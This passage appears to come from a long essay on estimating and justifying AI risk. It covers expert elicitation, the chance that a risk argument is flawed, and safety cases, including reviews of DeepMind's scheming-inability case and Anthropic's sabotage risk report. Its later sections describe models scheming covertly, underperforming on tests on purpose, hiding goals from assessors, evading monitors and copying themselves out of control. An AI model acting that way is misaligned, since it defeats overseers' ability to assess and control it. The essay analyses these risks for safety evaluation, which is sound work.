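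The booster rockets had a longer record. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs, and accepted that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

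The Shuttle flew 110 times after Challenger, and one of those flights, Columbia's in 2003, lost the vehicle and crew. The chance of at least one loss in 110 flights was about 67 per cent if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about 0.1 per cent if it was the managers' 1 in 100,000. A single loss cannot establish the exact rate, but it is strong evidence against the managers' figure.

NASA had a mathematical model for the part whose failure destroyed Challenger, a rubber seal in a booster rocket joint. Hot gas had eroded such seals on earlier flights, and officials predicted the erosion with a formula fitted to data on a similar material, although some measurements were twice the predicted value. On one flight the gas had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which seals failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers had not meant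 the seals to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint.

A risk number can therefore come with a formula and still lack an explanation. Jones and colleagues also fitted a curve, a line through the riskiest queries, but they compared its forecasts with measured results. NASA's officials relied on their curve for flights under conditions they did not understand, and treated each safe landing as further support for it.

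### Asking about the steps or about the total

A security specialist could estimate the number of extra attacks directly, without a tree. Murray and colleagues give reasons for and against using a tree. Its narrow questions are easier to answer, and the answers show which step limits the attackers. But specialists often know how an operation tends to turn out without knowing every route to that outcome, and a tree will leave out some routes. Experts who answer narrow questions may also imagine different attacks, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could happen.

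Agreement about the steps can also hide disagreement about the total. Suppose two experts agree that there are now 20 attempts a year and that the new model would raise the success rate to 8 per cent. One expects profitable attacks to attract more criminals and double the attempts, which gives 3.2 successes a year. The other expects companies to improve their defences and bring the success rate back to 5 per cent, which gives 1.0. A tree that leaves out these reactions gives 1.6, and the experts' agreement on its inputs makes that number look much more certain than it is.

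Defenders of the tree can answer that it helped locate the disagreement. If the two experts had given only their totals, 3.2 and 1.0, nobody would have known that they differed about how criminals and companies would react. Analysts can add those reactions to the tree and ask the experts about them. They can also ask for the total separately and investigate if it differs greatly from the total calculated from the tree.

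It is not yet known which approach is more accurate for AI. Some studies from the 1980s and 1990s, on other subjects, found that people make better estimates when the question is broken up for them. Murray and colleagues have compared their estimates with one another and with specialists' judgement, but they still list comparing them with real events among their remaining work. One plan is to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out parts of an attack.

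### The chance that the argument is flawed

A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the underlying theory may be wrong, the model may misrepresent the situation, or someone may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. Let X be the harm and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

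P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The result is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. Almost all of this comes from the second term. If the developer refined the calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. If outside reviewers checked the argument and reduced the chance of a flaw to 1 in 10,000, the total would fall to about one in ten million.

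Ord and colleagues apply this to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have not published a probability for such a disaster, but one of them gave a figure of less than 10^−40 at a conference. If there were a one in a trillion chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one in a trillion chance of disaster if it was, the total would be 10^−24. That is still negligible, but it is ten thousand trillion times the stated figure. Nobody is confident enough in a physical argument to justify a number like 10^−40.

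The formula does not imply that every small probability is too low. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a lottery with a billion players. Misunderstanding the lottery is no reason to think that one player is more likely to win than another, so each player's chance remains one in a billion. In an election, by contrast, suppose a forecaster's model gives the incumbent a one in a billion chance of losing. If the model turns out to be worthless, people should go back to what they thought before, perhaps that the race was even. With a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is worthless, the incumbent's chance of losing is about 1 in 2,000.

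The total therefore depends heavily on the risk if the argument fails (the fallback risk), which is itself a judgement. In the developer's case, a fallback risk of 1 in 1,000 gives a total of about one in a million, while a fallback risk of one in a million would give only two in a billion. A developer who applies the correction should publish the fallback risk and the reasons for it.

The correction matters much less for larger probabilities. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw can move the 8 per cent estimate for ransomware attacks only to between 7.99 and 8.09 per cent. The experts' range of 6 to 15 per cent is a far bigger source of doubt for that estimate.

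A second, independent argument can help support an estimate of a very small risk. If two arguments each support an estimate of one in a billion, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If we again assume that the risk is 1 in 1,000 in that case, the total risk is about two in a billion. But two teams that rely on the same theory or data may make the same mistake.

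### Lohn's die and the Bayesian reply

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) objects that a single probability combines randomness with ignorance and hides how much there is of each. He imagines a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one face has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to the degree 1/6, which he calls *Belief*. At most four faces can have a star, so the *Plausibility* of rolling one is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3.

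Lohn proposes that experts report their views as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the harm will occur, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is

p = C / (C + N).

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which gives a probability of 1/3. The probability does not depend on I, so different states of knowledge can produce the same number. Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] give 0.25. The first expert claims to know everything about the chances. The second has almost no evidence either way, and their Plausibility for the harm is 0.997.

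Lohn uses the triplets to reinterpret a disagreement between two groups who estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe. Sceptics put it at 0.001 and a concerned group at 0.25. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the other group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. In that case they would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it. The groups weren't asked, so we don't know whether they meant this. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

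Combining experts' answers is harder. Suppose one expert is 15 per cent certain of a catastrophe and another is 20 per cent certain. If both are otherwise ignorant, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.32. If each instead assigns the remainder to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined Belief of 0.042 and another gives 0.03. Lohn admits that the choice among rules is an important shortcoming, and that some rules can give paradoxical results. He also accepts that experts may find Belief and Plausibility no easier to estimate accurately than probability.

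Paté-Cornell takes the Bayesian position that probability can measure both randomness and ignorance. If nobody knows whether a die is balanced, an analyst can assign probabilities to the ways it might be unbalanced, then calculate the probability of each result. The same method works for Lohn's die, where the analyst could give each hidden face an even chance of having a star.

| Stars on the three hidden faces | Probability of this number | Chance of rolling a star |
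|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4/6 |

The average chance of a star is 5/12, or about 42 per cent. The lowest and highest values in the last column are Lohn's Belief and Plausibility, so a Bayesian who publishes the whole table also shows how much is unknown. The 5/12 is enough for someone who must bet on one roll, but someone who can first pay to look at the hidden faces needs the rest of the table to decide whether to do so.

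Lohn can reply that nothing in the evidence supports even odds for the hidden faces. If each had a one in three chance of a star, like the visible ones, the average would be 1/3. The Bayesian has to choose an assumption and should state it. Lohn's triplet doesn't require that choice, but someone who knows only that Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility 4/6 doesn't know whether to accept an even bet on a star. Similarly, a developer can say how little it knows about a model's risks but still has to decide whether to release the model.

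## Safety cases: whether a risk claim needs an argument that outsiders can test

Many safety engineers think a developer facing that much uncertainty can use a probability to justify a release only as part of a safety case, which lets outsiders check what the developer claims, what evidence it has and which doubts might overturn its conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since adopted them for cars, health care and high-rise buildings, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

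### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases for AI usually consist of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is material, such as test results or logs, that establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

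The developer of the medical assistant might claim that next month the current version will recommend a dangerous dose in fewer than two in a million public queries. Its evidence is the earlier count of 100 dangerous doses in 100 million randomly chosen answers. That count supports the claim only if the reviewers recognised nearly all the dangerous doses, and if next month's queries and software resemble those that produced the sample. Each condition needs its own evidence. To test the first, the developer could mix known dangerous answers into the sample and count how many the reviewers catch.

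A defeater is a reason that, if true, undermines a step in the case. Suppose a pharmacist discovers that the reviewers missed half the dangerous doses because they did not know the brand names. The true rate would then be about two in a million, and the claim would fail. Safety engineers call this an *undercutting* defeater because it breaks the connection between the evidence and the claim. A second sample with a rate of five in a million would be a *rebutting* defeater because it is direct evidence that the claim is false.

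Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a stricter version of this approach called *Assurance 2.0*. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes and applies it. Whoever writes the case must explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one, and why each piece of evidence supports the claim attached to it. They must also look for reasons to doubt the argument, called defeaters, and answer them. If a doubt remains, they must assess the risk it leaves and justify accepting it.

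The aim is *indefeasible* confidence, which means that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. This doesn't require certainty. The assistant's developer can leave open whether the harm rate is 0.9 or 1.1 in a million, because both are below the claimed limit of two in a million.

### A score below a threshold

Lee and colleagues illustrate statistical reasoning with a much shorter argument. An organisation has set a risk threshold of 0.25 for a newly developed system that analyses processes. Testing and field data give the system a risk score of 0.18, which is below the threshold, so the organisation considers the system acceptable.

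The comparison is correct, but it leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the decision.

| What the example leaves unsaid | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What the score measures | It could be a probability, an expected loss or a grade that somebody assigned |
| The harm, the users and the period | An 18 per cent chance of a late invoice is very different from an 18 per cent chance of an injury |
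| The margin of error | If 0.18 means 18 failures in 100 trials, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.27 and includes the threshold; for 180 in 1,000 it runs from 0.157 to 0.205 |
| Where the field data come from | A new system has little record of its own, so the data may come from a small pilot or an older system |
| Why the threshold is 0.25 | The organisation might have chosen it after seeing the score |
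| What would overturn the conclusion | An update or a new group of users could make the score out of date |

Beyond the comparison, Lee and colleagues ask anyone who relies on thresholds to define the measures, account for uncertainty, justify the thresholds and include an independent review. They found that published safety cases often lack such details. In the 112 studies they analysed, claims that a system was no worse than some baseline often came without numerical limits or any explanation of whether the baseline itself was safe.

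Lee and colleagues give readers more information in their own case study, in which a government office replaces one of the two people who assess suppliers' bids with an AI model. On 200 synthetic bids, human pairs were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time and human-AI pairs 2.8 per cent, both below the limit of 5 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is at least as consistent as the old one.

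If the percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the two processes differ by less than half a bid. Six inconsistent bids out of 200 would give an interval of about 1.1 to 6.4 per cent, which includes the 5 per cent limit. The human and the AI could also agree and both be wrong, for example by overrating the same supplier. Readers can raise these doubts because Lee and colleagues published the comparison, the number of bids and the limit, whereas the bare score of 0.18 comes with no comparable information.

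### DeepMind's case about scheming

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that conflict with its developer's intentions. The researchers did not try to show that the model had no such aims. They argued that it could not cause severe harm even if it did:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing how people are using it and being able to act on that knowledge.
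2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm.

The argument is valid, but its apparent margin of safety depends on severe harm requiring both abilities and on the two sets of tests erring independently. If each set has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly clearing the model and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent. But if either ability is enough for severe harm, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one error, which is 19 per cent. The errors may also have a common cause, since a model that deliberately performs badly on tests could be wrongly cleared by both sets.

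The first premise therefore needs the closest examination. Barrett's review team had six members, who each worked about one day a week for three months, about four person-months in all. They tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, in order to counter a developer's natural tendency to look for confirmation.

DeepMind had supported the first premise partly by claiming that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In each case, a single change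 got through ordinary checks without anyone needing exceptional stealth, and it reached a system where it could do great damage.

CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital, which lost less than $500 million. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. A defender of DeepMind could also object that both incidents were accidents, while the safety case concerns deliberate deception. That objection requires a narrower claim than the one in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Even then, a hostile model might need to submit only one damaging change that looks like an honest mistake.

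The reviewers also described how an AI model could cause severe harm without stealth or situational awareness. In their example, an engineer lets a coding assistant change the settings of a cloud service, and a colleague approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. When traffic rises, the service fails for payment companies, airlines and hospitals. The assistant needs only to be able to write and change code, though stealth and situational awareness would help a malicious assistant cause such an outage.

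### How much the tests support the claims

To assess the second premise, the reviewers asked whether DeepMind's test results would be more expected if a claim were true than if it were false. A *confirmation measure* expresses this comparison as a number. A common one is the likelihood ratio,

P(E | C) / P(E | not C),

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence makes no difference, and a higher ratio means that it supports the claim. As in Carnap's contrast, this measures how much the evidence adds, not how firmly anyone should finally believe the claim.

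Suppose a model without stealth would fail a test of stealth 95 per cent of the time, and a stealthy model 19 per cent of the time. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the chance that the model lacks stealth from 50 to 83 per cent. But a stealthy model might fail on purpose to avoid attention. If it would fail 76 per cent of the time, the ratio is only 1.25, and the same result raises the chance from 50 to 56 per cent.

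A safety case can easily count the same evidence more than once. DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness. Nine of them required the model to realise that it could not complete a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers thought there were only about three distinct tests. If each test had a likelihood ratio of 2, 11 independent tests would have a combined ratio of 2,048, which would raise even odds to 99.95 per cent confidence. Three would have a combined ratio of 8, which would raise even odds to 89 per cent.

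Instead of publishing such numbers, the reviewers graded the support in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They thought that the probabilities would be highly subjective and that many of the results overlapped. A more exact calculation would also not settle the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results applied to real use. The two team members who weighed the evidence found it useful to examine each result this way, but did not find the outputs directly useful.

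| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably notice and remove obstacles in the way these tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

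The support is weaker for deployment because the tests mostly examined the model alone in single sessions. A deployed model may have tools, a memory and instructions that describe its surroundings, so it may not need to discover this information. Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the support. In these, the model had to cover up its actions or word forbidden content so that a monitoring program missed it. In a third, the model had to influence human decisions, and it could have failed because it was unpersuasive.

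The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind beyond some clarification of the main claim before they began and a chance for DeepMind to comment on a draft near the end. They therefore had to define severe harm themselves. DeepMind had written that the case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers did not know whether this meant the laboratory or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it only as research.

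That last uncertainty affects how much the criticism should count. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, and a research paper that falls short of this standard may still be good research. They called the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing advanced models, and DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters they listed. Bloomfield also helped to devise the method that the team used, and some of the faults the reviewers found are departures from its conventions, such as the use of an either-or argument for the second premise. The CrowdStrike example and the overlap among the 11 tests would be problems under any method.

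### Risk ratings in words

In a pilot report on its models as of summer 2025, Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In early 2026, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 almost the same rating in a report on sabotage.

The 2026 report makes four general claims and considers eight ways the model could create the conditions for a catastrophe, such as hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models or copying itself out of the company's control. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, reviewed two versions of the report and recommends its review of the first. The judgements in the table come from its review of the second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which reaches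 the same overall conclusion as the first review.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
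| Limits on its reasoning and planning, together with safeguards, make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | Significant issues | Agrees |

METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It could accept this conclusion while doubting that the model could not hide its goals, because the other claims would still limit the risk if that one were false. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the model has dangerous goals, a 1 in 2 chance that it could hide them, and a 1 in 50 chance that it could then get past the remaining obstacles. The overall risk is then 1 in 2,000. It would only double, to 1 in 1,000, if the model could certainly hide its goals, but it would rise 50-fold, to 1 in 40, if the model could certainly get past the remaining obstacles.

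METR doubted the assessment partly because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. METR also pointed to less serious misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. Anthropic had not specified what kind of misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals, or how often it would have to occur, so it is hard to know what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

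METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own. The company relied mainly on a small employee survey, which METR did not expect to reliably detect worrying new abilities. METR raised a similar doubt about surveys in a review of another Anthropic risk report.

METR had much better access than DeepMind's reviewers. It read the unredacted report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. After Anthropic explained how it had checked its training tasks for harmful incentives, METR reduced one objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also told METR about faults in an experiment on whether the model could secretly complete suspicious tasks, and said the model had probably done worse than the published result showed. The disclosure slightly reduced METR's concern about that ability, but made it slightly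 more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in other experiments. The public can read METR's conclusions from these exchanges but cannot check all the information behind them.

A rating in words can stay the same while the risk changes. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to do so, but gave it almost the same risk rating as Opus 4 and 4.1. It rated the risk "very low" again for Opus 5 in July 2026, then "low" for Opus 5.5 in September.

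A change like the last one could mean that the model is more dangerous, that the evidence for its safety is weaker, or that the company is using its words differently. Readers can also infer little about the size of the change from its direction. Suppose "very low" means below 1 in 1,000. A rise from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 900 would change the rating, while a hundredfold rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 would not. A developer that prefers words to numbers can reduce this problem by defining its categories and explaining what evidence led it to move a model from one to another.

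The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also allows developers to express risk estimates in numbers, words or both. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They also agree to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, including their safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

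These conditions are defeaters that the developer has to name in advance. A developer could therefore meet the code's requirements with a rating of "low" and detailed reasons, but not with a score of 0.18 and no reasons. But the justification goes to a regulator, so other outsiders may see only a summary.

### Whether the person who decides understands the case

A company can have a good safety case that the person who approves the release does not understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues address this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). They argue that in the past, people who wrote a good safety case showed by doing so that they understood the system. This inference is becoming less reliable because companies work under time pressure and can use AI to write documents that look coherent.

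They propose that decision-makers show that they understand four things:

- the decision and its circumstances
- why they have framed the decision in this way
- the system and its surroundings
- the argument that the system is safe

The decision-maker should be able to explain each of these, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it, which gives 20 combinations to test.

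An examiner might test whether a manager who had to approve the medical assistant could make predictions by asking how the harm rate would change if hostile queries became twice as common. The manager would need to know the separate rates for hostile and ordinary queries, not just the overall rate. To test whether the manager could challenge the case, the examiner might ask what would make the count of dangerous doses misleading. A good answer would mention that reviewers might not recognise every brand name.

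The proposal draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that people can understand a subject partly through *felicitous falsehoods*, simplifications that are false but true enough for the purpose. The deployment-risk formula, for example, assumes that queries are independent, which is not true enough if dangerous answers come in bursts. The company would have to identify such simplifications and explain why they are good enough for the decision. It would also have to show that the argument is coherent, is based on evidence and either agrees with what others know or explains why it does not.

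The decision-maker would then write a personal statement claiming to understand enough to make the decision. They would give evidence for this claim, list what they do not understand, and judge whether each gap matters. They would also record any unease about the case, since a vague worry may lead to a defeater that nobody has yet stated.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. Doing so led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They devised tests for every combination of the four objects and five abilities, but nobody has taken them yet. The trial therefore gives some reason to think that the method helps people build a case, but no evidence that it can distinguish managers who understand a case from those who have learned the expected answers.

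A person who passes such tests may still make a bad decision, such as accepting a risk they understand well because a competitor is about to release a similar product. The proposal would at least make it harder for them to claim afterwards that nobody had explained the risk.

### Persuasive arguments, slow reviews and good records

A well-organised argument can persuade people without being sound. Safety engineers use the term *paper safety* for safety cases that only justify what a company has already decided to do. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

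Feakins and colleagues criticize how AI developers use safety cases. In many of the cases they discuss, developers argue at release that nobody has found a serious problem. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in tests. If engineers begin the case early, they can still change the design when they find a weakness. A company that writes its case the week before a launch has much less reason to look for weaknesses.

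Publishing the steps of an argument also makes persuasive mistakes easier to catch. DeepMind's critics could attack the premise about stealth only because DeepMind had stated it. Outside reviewers can still miss mistakes, because they may share the developer's assumptions, and the chance of an undetected flaw limits how small a risk any argument can support. But a number published without an argument can contain the same errors, and outsiders have fewer ways to find them.

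Slow review is a more practical difficulty. The review of DeepMind's case took three months and covered only one round of criticism, with no revised case to examine afterwards. Anthropic's ratings for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were only two months apart, so a three-month review could finish after a newer model had replaced the one under review. METR's review of Opus 4.6 appeared weeks after the model's public release, so it could inform later decisions about the model but not the release itself.

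Part of the delay is avoidable. DeepMind's reviewers first read the case independently, and together they noticed many of the problems they later worked out in detail. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case at that stage and asked for the missing information. A developer could also give reviewers access during development, as Feakins and colleagues' approach would suggest, and ask them to recheck only the steps that an update affects, though it would still need to know which steps those were. If a careful review takes longer than the time available, the developer can delay the release or limit it to a smaller group of users.

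METR's own reasoning supports the objection that a good record matters more than understanding. METR wrote that it would be less confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 if the model had not been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". Someone might conclude that the safety case added little, and that developers should release models gradually and watch what happens.

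A record of this length is by itself weak evidence about rare catastrophes. By the rule of three, four weeks without a catastrophe are compatible with an average of up to 0.75 a week, or 39 a year. The absence of surprising new abilities is more informative, because millions of users would probably have found some if they existed. This supports METR's judgement of what the model can do, and therefore the claim that it could not easily cause great harm. But a model that hides its abilities or waits for a better opportunity could have the same record.

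For frequent and less serious harms, a record of past use can provide most of the evidence, as with the count of 100 million answers. The safety case could be short, but it would still have to show that the record applies to the new users and to the current version of the assistant. If an update changes how the assistant looks up doses, the developer needs either a new count or a reason to think that the change does not affect the risk.
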